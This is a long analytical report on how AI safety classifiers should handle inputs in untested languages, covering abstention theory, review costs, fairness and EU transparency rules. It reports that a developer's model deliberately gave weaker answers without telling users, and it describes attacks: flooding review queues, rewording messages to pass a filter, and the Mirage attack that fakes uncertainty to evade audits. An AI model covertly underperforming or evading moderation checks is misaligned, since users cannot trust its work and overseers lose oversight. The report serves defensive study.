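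SelectiveNet, a neural network designed to abstain when its confidence is low, had an error rate of 0.81 per cent on the set with capitals and 76.78 per cent on the set with copied mistakes. It made almost no errors on ordinary letters, so the second figure probably covers only the copies. SelectiveNet processes each letter separately, so it is no more likely to abstain on the three-thousandth copy of a mistake than on the first.

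Most tests of the detectors in the previous section used inputs that nobody had chosen for looking familiar. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, flagged 98.4 per cent of harmless Swahili conversations, which were machine translations. That result doesn't show how often it would flag inputs that someone had picked because the detector accepts them.

Operators can also weaken a detector by automatically adding live messages to its reference data, because users then help decide what counts as familiar. In the Swahili experiment, 20 examples were enough to stop most of the warnings.

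### Flooded queues and provoked refusals

Someone can overwhelm human reviewers by sending more messages than they can read. Suppose two Zulu-speaking reviewers can each read 240 messages a day, and the service normally holds 400 a day for them, which leaves room for 80 more. If someone sends 4,000 extra harmless messages in one day, 3,920 messages will be waiting that evening. At 80 a day, the reviewers will need seven weeks to catch up.

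The operator could let the backlog through unread, but that may be what the sender wanted. If it refused the backlog, escalation would in effect block Zulu speakers. Limiting how many held messages each account can have would help, but not much if new accounts are free. A separate queue for accounts with a long history would also help, but honest newcomers would wait longest. Using a stronger checker or a less capable answering model works better, because the operator can buy more computing faster than it can hire Zulu speakers, though the sender can still drive up the computing bill.

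Blocking has a different weakness. If an assistant refuses to summarise any shared document that contains out-of-coverage text, anyone who can add a line of such text can stop everyone else from getting a summary. The same could happen to a discussion page or to customer reviews of a rival's product. The operator can limit the damage by leaving out only the out-of-coverage text, telling the reader about the omission and summarising the rest.

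### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Abstaining is the response to deliberately chosen inputs with the best-developed theory. Goldwasser and colleagues asked what guarantees are possible for an abstaining classifier against someone who knows everything about it.

In this set-up, the learner trains a classifier on *n* labelled examples from an ordinary source. An adversary, who can inspect the training data and the classifier, takes *n* new inputs from the same source and replaces as many as they like with anything they choose. The learner then receives the whole altered set without labels and decides which inputs to abstain on.

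They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together:

- the classifier gives wrong verdicts on at most a share ε of the altered set
- its rule for abstaining would reject at most a share ε of the original, ordinary inputs

The value of ε is

√(2*d* log₂(2*n*) / *n*) + log₂(1/δ) / *n*.

Here *d* is the VC dimension of the family of rules the learner can choose from. It measures how flexible the family is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. When *d* is 10 and there are a million training examples and a million test inputs, ε is about 2 per cent.

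The guarantee sets no fixed limit on how many of the chosen inputs the classifier rejects. No useful limit is possible, because an adversary could replace every input with one that the training data provide no information about. But if the adversary replaces 30 per cent of the inputs, the classifier will reject at most 30 per cent plus ε of the full set after replacement.

#### Why it works

The method, called Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches the family for a second rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees on many of the test inputs. If it finds one, the training data doesn't determine which rule is right, so Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs.

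The proof assumes that the correct rule is in the family. If the classifier were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would qualify as the second rule the search looks for, so the search would continue. Rejectron rejects few ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and new ordinary inputs come from the same source.

The unlabelled test inputs show where an attacker is concentrating. Suppose all inputs lie on a line, the harmful ones fill one unknown stretch of it, and the training data contain only harmless examples. The harmful stretch could be in any gap between those examples. The learner can't abstain in every gap, because some ordinary inputs will fall in the gaps too. But if 500 test inputs land in one narrow gap, the learner can abstain there. A classifier that judges inputs one at a time couldn't detect the cluster.

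A chatbot has to answer before the day's other messages arrive, so it can't use the method unchanged. An operator could run the method every night on the day's messages and send suspicious clusters to a reviewer, but by then the chatbot would already have sent the first harmful answers.

#### Who the guarantee leaves out

The limit on wrongful rejections applies only to messages from the same source as the training data. If those data are all in English, a classifier can abstain on every honest Zulu message and still satisfy the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining at different rates for different groups can do harm, and that designers could use the method instead of collecting representative data.

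The guarantee also weakens when no rule in the family is always right, which is likely for harm because people disagree about what is harmful. If the best available rule is wrong on 2 per cent of ordinary inputs and 2 per cent of chosen ones, no method can guarantee that errors and wrongful rejections will both stay below 5 per cent.

### Why large classifiers are out of reach

A modern guard model is far too flexible for the formula to be useful. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), the VC dimension of such a network grows roughly with its number of parameters times its number of layers. A network with a billion parameters and 20 layers would have a VC dimension on the order of 20 billion or more. At 20 billion, an ε of 10 per cent would require about 190 trillion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones, whereas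 Feng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 85,000 conversations.

This calculation is rough, and language models aren't piecewise linear, but a more exact one would be very unlikely to make the guarantee achievable. A small classifier on top of a fixed embedding comes closer, because a linear rule that uses 3,000 numbers per message has a VC dimension of 3,001, which lowers the requirement to about 15 million labelled examples. But the proof would then work only if a single linear rule could separate harmful from harmless messages in every language, including those the embedding model handles badly.

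Rejectron also needs a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples. Ordinary neural network training finds a good rule but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one.

None of this shows that the approach fails in practice. In the experiment with letters, a much simpler version of it trained a second model to distinguish test letters from training letters, and abstained on letters that clearly came from the test set. It kept errors and wrongful rejections low on both sets.

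### Later results

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker training routine is enough, one that only has to handle labelling errors in one direction. Their method groups inputs by whether the classifier labels them harmful or harmless, then searches each group for test inputs that clearly differ from the training data.

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first efficient methods for simple rules such as linear separators and decision trees, but the training inputs must follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the approach much faster for several richer families of rules, again for particular training distributions. Messages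 to a chatbot are unlikely to follow any of the distributions these papers assume.

An assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that rejecting single inputs is no harder than the cruder task of accepting or rejecting a whole test set, if nothing is assumed about the training data. Researchers already had strong evidence that rejecting single inputs is intractable even for linear separators, and the same evidence now applies to the cruder task. But the difficulty disappears for linear separators if the learner can select examples and ask for their labels before the test. An operator could do something similar by paying people to label messages near the classifier's decision boundary.

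*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the nearest result for neural networks. It covers networks with a small, fixed number of layers that predict a number instead of a label, and the learner must accept or reject the entire test set. A service that followed this rule might have to suspend its classifier for everyone because of a few hundred strange messages.

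#### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) removed the need to have the whole test set in advance. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, they studied a learner that must respond to each input as it arrives, while an adversary inserts any number of inputs. For most families of rules, their method requires the learner to know the distribution of ordinary inputs.

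Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, dropped that requirement and found a trade-off between making fewer mistakes and making fewer wrongful abstentions. They proved that, for one very simple family of rules, any learner has some sequence of a million inputs on which it makes, on average, at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions. Their method can keep both totals growing more slowly than the number of inputs. If the adversary adapts to the learner's responses, they have proved this only for some families, including linear classifiers.

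In the basic version of both models, the learner finds out the correct label after every input, but a chatbot's operator seldom does unless somebody reads the message. Both models also let the learner abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, so the theory limits mistakes under attack but not the reviewing work the attack creates. With only two Zulu-speaking reviewers, the operator would need seven weeks to clear 4,000 abstentions.

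*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, which could matter for an AI agent that has to decide when to stop and ask for help.

### Whether to publish the gaps

A developer needs to know which languages are untested to block or escalate inputs in them. AWS and Microsoft both publish lists, which someone looking for an untested language to exploit can also read.

Publishing a list of the inputs a classifier has been validated on helps an attacker if the system lets untested inputs through, because the attacker can see where to try first. The attacker gains little if the system refuses those inputs or holds them for a competent reviewer. Keeping the list secret also hampers developers more than attackers, because an attacker can try several languages and needs only one success, while a developer has to measure error rates in every language its customers use.

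Publishing error rates for each language is riskier than publishing a list of tested languages. If a table showed a recall of 10 per cent in one language, an attacker would know to use that language without having to search for a weak one. A vendor could publish the list and share the rates only with customers, but outside researchers would then have no way to check the rates.

Anthropic faced a related choice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that users couldn't see. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that Claude would give less effective help with building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure. As Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, users would get deliberately weakened answers without being told. Requests about cybersecurity and biology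 instead went openly to a less capable model.

Anthropic said it introduced the restriction because recent models can speed up their own development (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical safeguard "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

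Critics objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said that losing access to leading models for his work in such an underhand way was "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

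Within about a day, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might get more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

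There is a good security reason to hide a safeguard. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a visible block, attackers reworded their messages until they got through. But a hidden safeguard hides its mistakes from honest users, who can't tell a weakened answer from the model's best effort and so have no reason to complain. A Zulu speaker silently given a weaker model would have the same problem. An operator can tell that person why the answer is limited without publishing error rates for every language, and can limit how often one account receives these notices.

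### Testing against people who are trying

Researchers could measure much of this by hiring teams of testers to attack a private copy of a service, with a harmless stand-in for the forbidden content. Each team would face a version that does one of four things with out-of-coverage inputs: pass them through, block them, abstain on them or escalate them. Half the teams would receive the coverage list. The researchers would count the attempts each team needed before its first success. They would also run ordinary Zulu messages through each version to count wrongful refusals and delays.

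Keeping the list secret would help very little if teams needed 5 attempts with it and 6 without it, but vendors would have a good reason to withhold the details if teams needed 500 attempts without it. The testers should start only after the developers have finalized the detector and its threshold, so that the results measure how the detector handles deliberately novel inputs. A separate drill could fill the review queue with marked harmless messages and measure how long other users wait.

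Measuring the harm rate requires data from live services. A vendor could have Zulu readers label random samples of Zulu traffic for harm before and after it publishes that Zulu is untested, and have readers of languages whose published status hasn't changed do the same for those languages. If the harm rate rose only in Zulu, that would suggest that attackers read the vendor's list of untested languages.

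## What each response costs, and who bears the cost

This example uses invented numbers. A service receives 10,000 requests in Zulu, which is outside its classifier's validated coverage, and ten of them (0.1 per cent) are harmful. The classifier catches 40 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A missed harmful request counts as 1,000 units of loss, a wrongful block as 1, and a human review as 0.5. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the harmful requests and never block a harmless one.

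| Response | Missed harm | Wrongful blocks | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through | 6,000 | 100 | 0 | 6,100 |
| Send everything to reviewers | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,990 | 0 | 9,990 |

Review is cheapest by a small margin. If 1 per cent of the requests were harmful instead, blocking would be cheapest at 9,900, compared with 15,000 for review and about 60,100 for passing them through.

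The table has no row for abstaining because its cost depends on what the caller does next. Sending every "no verdict" input to a reviewer costs 6,000, and refusing them all costs 9,990. Letting them all in unchecked costs 10,000, which is more than the classifier's ordinary verdicts would have cost.

Escalating to a stronger automated checker might cost less than any of these. If the checker catches 70 per cent of the harmful requests, wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the harmless ones and costs 0.01 per request, the total is about 3,600. But if it actually catches only 40 per cent of the harmful requests in Zulu, the total is 6,600, and the operator would have done better to keep the original classifier.

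### Where the cheapest response changes

Chow's rule compares costs for a single message. The same comparison works for a whole language, with the harm rate *h* in place of the probability that one message is harmful. The average cost per request is:

- pass through: 600*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*)
- review: 0.5 + 100*h*
- block: 1 − *h*

Passing a request through costs the same as reviewing it when *h* is 0.49 / 499.99, or about 0.1 per cent. Reviewing it costs the same as blocking it when *h* is 0.5 / 101, or about 0.5 per cent. The operator should therefore pass requests through when *h* is below 0.1 per cent, review them when it is between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, and block them when it is higher. An operator with no Zulu-speaking reviewers should pass requests through when *h* is below about 0.16 per cent and block them when it is higher.

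These switching points are close together, and few operators know the harm rate in an untested language that precisely. If a Zulu speaker reads 1,000 randomly chosen requests and finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. The speaker would have to read about 3,000 and find nothing harmful to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

A small error near a switching point adds little cost, but the added cost grows quickly as the error gets larger. At a harm rate of 0.2 per cent, passing inputs through costs about 12,100, compared with 7,000 for review.

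### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the harm rate at 0.1 per cent.

| Change | Pass through | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,100 | 6,000 | 9,990 |
| Recall is 0% | 10,100 | 6,000 | 9,990 |
| Recall is 80% | 2,100 | 6,000 | 9,990 |
| A miss costs 100 | 700 | 5,100 | 9,990 |
| A miss costs 10,000 | 60,100 | 15,000 | 9,990 |
| Reviewers catch only 50% | 6,100 | 10,000 | 9,990 |
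| A wrongful block costs 5 | 6,500 | 6,000 | 49,950 |

The harm rate and the severity of a miss matter most. The totals depend on their product, so overestimating either one tenfold distorts the totals in almost the same way. Operators can measure the harm rate by reading messages, but the severity of a miss is partly a moral judgement, and people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten.

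Recall affects only the cost of passing inputs through, because review and blocking don't use the classifier. Blocking therefore becomes cheaper than review at a harm rate of 0.5 per cent, whatever the recall. At 80 per cent recall, passing inputs through is cheaper than review until the harm rate reaches 0.49 per cent, so review is the cheapest response only between 0.49 and 0.5 per cent.

False alarms add little to the cost here only because their rate is 1 per cent. At the error rates of HaloGuard's smaller classifier in Indian and Nepali languages, passing inputs through would cost about 7,400, nearly all of it from false alarms.

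The penalty assigned to a wrongful block is easy to set carelessly. A value of 1 may be fair for a question about pumpkin, but a refusal could do much more harm to a parent asking about a child's fever. Raising the value from 1 to 5 raises the harm rate at which blocking replaces review from 0.5 per cent to 4.3 per cent.

### The operator's share

The totals combine expenses and harms that fall on different people. The operator pays the reviewers, a wrongful block affects the person who sent the request, and a miss may hurt somebody who has never used the service.

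Suppose the operator pays for reviews in full but bears only a tenth of the other costs, through complaints, lost customers and lawsuits. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, passing requests through now costs the operator 610, blocking them costs 999 and reviewing them costs 5,100. Review is never the operator's cheapest choice, because it costs at least 0.5 per request and blocking costs at most 0.1. The operator will pass requests through when the harm rate is below about 0.16 per cent and block them when it is higher, even where review would have the lowest total cost across everyone affected.

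This gives regulators and large customers a reason to require review or testing through contracts or law. It also suggests that an operator's choice to block isn't good evidence that blocking is best for its users.

If the 10,000 requests come from 100 people who send 100 each, blocking refuses each person about 100 times. Passing through wrongly refuses each person about once and lets in six harmful requests in total. Review makes each person wait 100 times. Zulu speakers who write good English can avoid most of this by switching languages, so blocking most affects those who can't.

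### Abstaining can widen gaps in accuracy

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that having a classifier abstain only when it is unsure can make matters worse for the people it already serves badly. This can happen even if the operator's aim is to treat people more fairly.

They trained ordinary models on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer:

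| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | A chest tube or other support device |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negative words such as "not" |

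For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

The researchers divided each dataset into groups by correct answer and clue, such as "fluid, no device". They didn't give the models these group labels. They then raised the confidence a model needed before it could answer, and measured the accuracy of the remaining answers.

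As the model abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy did much less well. Its accuracy fell on CelebA, and sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell on Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments. On MultiNLI it rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model answered half the time, but the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions over the groups at random. The worst group would have been better off with the imaginary model.

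#### Why the gap grows

The explanation depends on the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence of τ removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ, leaving the confident right answers above τ and the confident mistakes below −τ.

Suppose the margins for harmful English messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred so that the classifier catches 90 per cent. With τ set to 1, it classifies 62 per cent of these messages and catches 98 per cent of those. Suppose the margins for harmful Zulu messages follow a curve of the same shape, but centred so that the classifier catches 40 per cent, as in the invented example. It then classifies only 33 per cent of them, and its recall on those falls to 32 per cent. More than half of the Zulu curve lies on the wrong side of zero, so discarding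 the margins closest to zero leaves a larger share of mistakes.

Jones and colleagues proved that this happens for a broad family of symmetric curves. Abstaining more can't lower a group's accuracy if it starts above 50 per cent, and can't raise it if it starts below. The margins of real classifiers are often lopsided, so the rule is only a guide for them.

An early version of HaloGuard treated non-Latin letters as a sign of danger. It made these errors with high confidence, so a rule that abstains only at low confidence would not have prevented them.

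#### A remedy and some later results

The researchers then trained a model with group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. This made accuracy much more even between groups, and abstaining then helped every group. Group DRO needs group labels during training. Language labels are fairly easy to get, but the operator would also need harmful and harmless examples in Zulu.

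Later work mostly supports the warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how a model's uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups, so abstaining can widen existing gaps. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that abstaining lowered the overall error rate but didn't make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. Abstaining improved one common fairness measure on some data and worsened it on other data, with no clear pattern. Methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures.

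However, some freedom to abstain can make fairness possible. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier sometimes can't meet certain fairness standards if it must answer every time. One such standard is equalised odds, which requires equal recall and equal false-alarm rates across groups. The paper also cites methods that Yin and colleagues designed in 2024 to balance abstentions between groups. But it warns that researchers usually check only broad groups, and that confidence-based abstention burdens small groups more. For example, a classifier might do well on African languages on average but badly on Tumbuka.

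Jones and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers and left the downsides of abstaining to future work. For untested languages, those downsides may be the bigger problem. An operator that abstains on all Zulu messages avoids giving Zulu speakers inaccurate verdicts only by giving them no verdicts at all. Abstaining on every message flagged by a detector like the one in MOOD would likewise leave nearly all harmless Swahili messages without a verdict.

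### Uncertainty as an excuse

Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions may also feign uncertainty to justify abstaining on people they would prefer not to serve.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender has its model report low confidence about them and sends them through a long review that many will abandon. A company could do the same with a safety classifier if it found Zulu-speaking customers unprofitable.

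The researchers built an attack called Mirage to show that this is practical. They further trained an existing model to keep giving the right answer with high confidence for everyone outside the targeted group. For the targeted group, they trained it to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with slightly more on the right one. With two possible answers, the right one might get 60 per cent. The model still picks the right answer, so an audit that checks only accuracy would miss the attack.

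An attack tested on loan data targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. It was designed to hold the model's confidence for this group near 60 per cent, though the model's accuracy for them stayed at about 94 per cent. Overall accuracy was 91.7 per cent before the attack and 91.8 per cent after it.

#### The proposed check

An auditor can detect the attack from that mismatch. If a model is right 94 per cent of the time when it reports 60 per cent confidence, the auditor has reason to investigate.

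The company may not want to hand over its model, and it could send the auditor false confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secret data behind it. The check, called Confidential Guardian, works in four steps:

1. The company commits to one model, so it can't swap in another during the audit.
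2. It runs the model on reference examples with known answers and proves that each score really came from that model.
3. It groups the answers by confidence.
4. It proves that, in every group, average confidence and actual accuracy differ by less than an agreed limit.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. In the experiments, the attack left a clear gap at the confidence level it targeted. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since a model's confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated by accident.

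The proof took less than a second per example for the small models used on loan and income data. For an image model, each example took about 333 seconds and required 1.27 gigabytes of communication. At that speed, 1,000 reference examples would take almost four days, and modern guard models are far larger than that image model.

The reference data must also include the people affected. The attack became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of the targeted group from that data. A regulator would therefore learn little about false uncertainty in Zulu from an audit without labelled Zulu messages.

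A company could turn people away more easily by never testing the classifier in Zulu, and this check wouldn't catch it. The company's uncertainty would be genuine, so it could refuse Zulu speakers for years while truthfully saying that it doesn't know the error rates. A deadline for testing, or a duty to explain why a language with many users remains untested, would do more to prevent this than a proof about confidence scores.

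### Refused or unprotected

Speakers of untested languages lose the service if the operator blocks their language, but they may get less protection than English speakers do if it passes their messages through. Which harm is greater depends on whom the classifier is meant to protect.

In game chat, the people who read a Zulu threat are mostly Zulu speakers. Blocking all Zulu messages protects them from abuse but stops them from talking to each other in their own language, while allowing the messages exposes them to more abuse. Since both the benefits and the harms fall mostly on the same people, the operator could let each player choose whether to hide messages in languages the classifier hasn't been tested on. This setting doesn't help someone who is threatened in messages they never see, but it is better than the operator guessing for everyone.

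A filter against help with biological weapons is different because a miss could hurt anyone. If the operator blocks questions in Zulu, Zulu speakers lose access to answers in order to protect people all over the world. Blocking can be right when the danger is great enough, but everyone who benefits from the protection should share the burden. The operator can spread that burden by paying for tests in Zulu, or by offering answers from a weaker model in the meantime.

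Refusals are easier to notice than misses, so an operator that counts only complaints will tend to worry too much about refusals in languages whose speakers complain in English, and too little about misses in any language.

Neither kind of harm is always worse. Under the invented weights, six misses do 60 times as much harm as 100 wrongful blocks, but 9,990 refusals do more harm than the six misses. Someone who thinks equal access is a right that shouldn't be weighed against other harms will reject this comparison altogether. They could still accept a short block with a fixed end date, because setting an end date means treating the gap as a fault to repair.

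### What companies must disclose in the EU

Users and regulators can't judge any of this without error rates for each language. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services that remains in force (EUR-Lex, 2026), requires some companies to publish them.

Article 15 requires online intermediaries, except most small firms, to report at least once a year on any automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Article 42 also requires very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give the accuracy indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States", according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

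The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format these reports must follow. Companies report accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall. They classify a post in several languages by the main language of the part that breaks the rules. A video with harmless German speech and illegal English subtitles counts as English.

Very large platforms report twice a year, and the first reports in the new format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

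#### The first reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined what eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. By their count, only four gave figures by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven, though the paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as being by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

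Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A figure for Sweden mixes posts in Swedish, English, Arabic and Finnish, so good results in Swedish could hide poor ones in Arabic.

The overall figures show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
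| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy, presumably after rounding, although its systems caught only about half of what they should have. Accuracy, like selective risk, can mislead when harmful posts are rare, so recall is the better measure to check first.

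The companies measure their own performance, and their figures may not be comparable. YouTube's recall of 0.15 per cent may reflect an unusual way of counting. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in all eight platforms' data and advise caution in using it.

#### Who falls outside the duty

Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but the duty to report accuracy by language applies only to very large online platforms (VLOPs). The Commission's reporting form marks the rows for accuracy by language "Only for VLOPs". OpenAI has to assess and reduce serious risks by January 2027, but it doesn't have to publish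 its classifiers' recall in Polish or Greek.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They see a case for including it in the risk assessment as a "related system".

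Reddit and Roblox are now very large platforms, so they will have to report by language. Roblox is a useful addition because a threat missed on a gaming service can reach another player directly.

Other chatbots aren't designated this way, so the breakdown by language doesn't apply to them. A company that only sells a classifier, as AWS does with Guardrails, also seems to fall outside the duty, because the act applies to the service that moderates its users' content. A small company that builds a chatbot with such a classifier is usually exempt even from the general report.

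The duty also covers only the EU's official languages, so a platform can meet it in full without testing Zulu. Nor does it have to test Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak. The form has no rows for encodings or programming languages either.

Publishing recall by language could help attackers find the language with the lowest recall. Article 42 lets very large services remove details from their public risk assessments and audits if publishing them would create serious security weaknesses, but that exception doesn't mention the accuracy figures. EU law therefore in effect requires the largest platforms to publish those figures for each official language, despite the risk.

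### Replacing the invented numbers

An operator could replace most of the invented numbers with measurements. It could pay Zulu speakers to label about 3,000 randomly chosen messages, enough to show whether the harm rate is likely to be below 0.1 per cent. A second group could check the first group's labels, because the 90 per cent catch rate for reviewers is as uncertain as the classifier's recall.

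Measuring the harm from refusals requires a different kind of study. For a low-risk service, the operator could randomly assign accounts to receive a refusal, a delayed answer or an immediate answer from a weaker model. It would then count how many people repeat the question in English, how many come back the next week and how many leave for good. Interviews in Zulu would help explain the results, especially for people who leave without complaining. The study should exclude urgent questions, such as those about health.

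Nobody can run such an experiment on biological weapons, so any estimate of the harm from a miss will remain a judgement. The operator can still publish the estimate it used, and a regulator or a group of Zulu speakers can then check whether another reasonable estimate would change the decision.

Outside researchers may also get some of the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's designation lets approved researchers request data on serious risks and how well OpenAI reduces them. Those researchers could ask for refusal rates, waiting times and measured recall in each language, including languages outside the EU's 24 official ones.

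If most Zulu speakers who are refused repeat their question in English within a minute and get a good answer, a cost of 1 for a wrongful block may be about right. If half of them never return, the cost is probably much higher, and an operator that starts blocking at a harm rate of 0.5 per cent has set its threshold too low.
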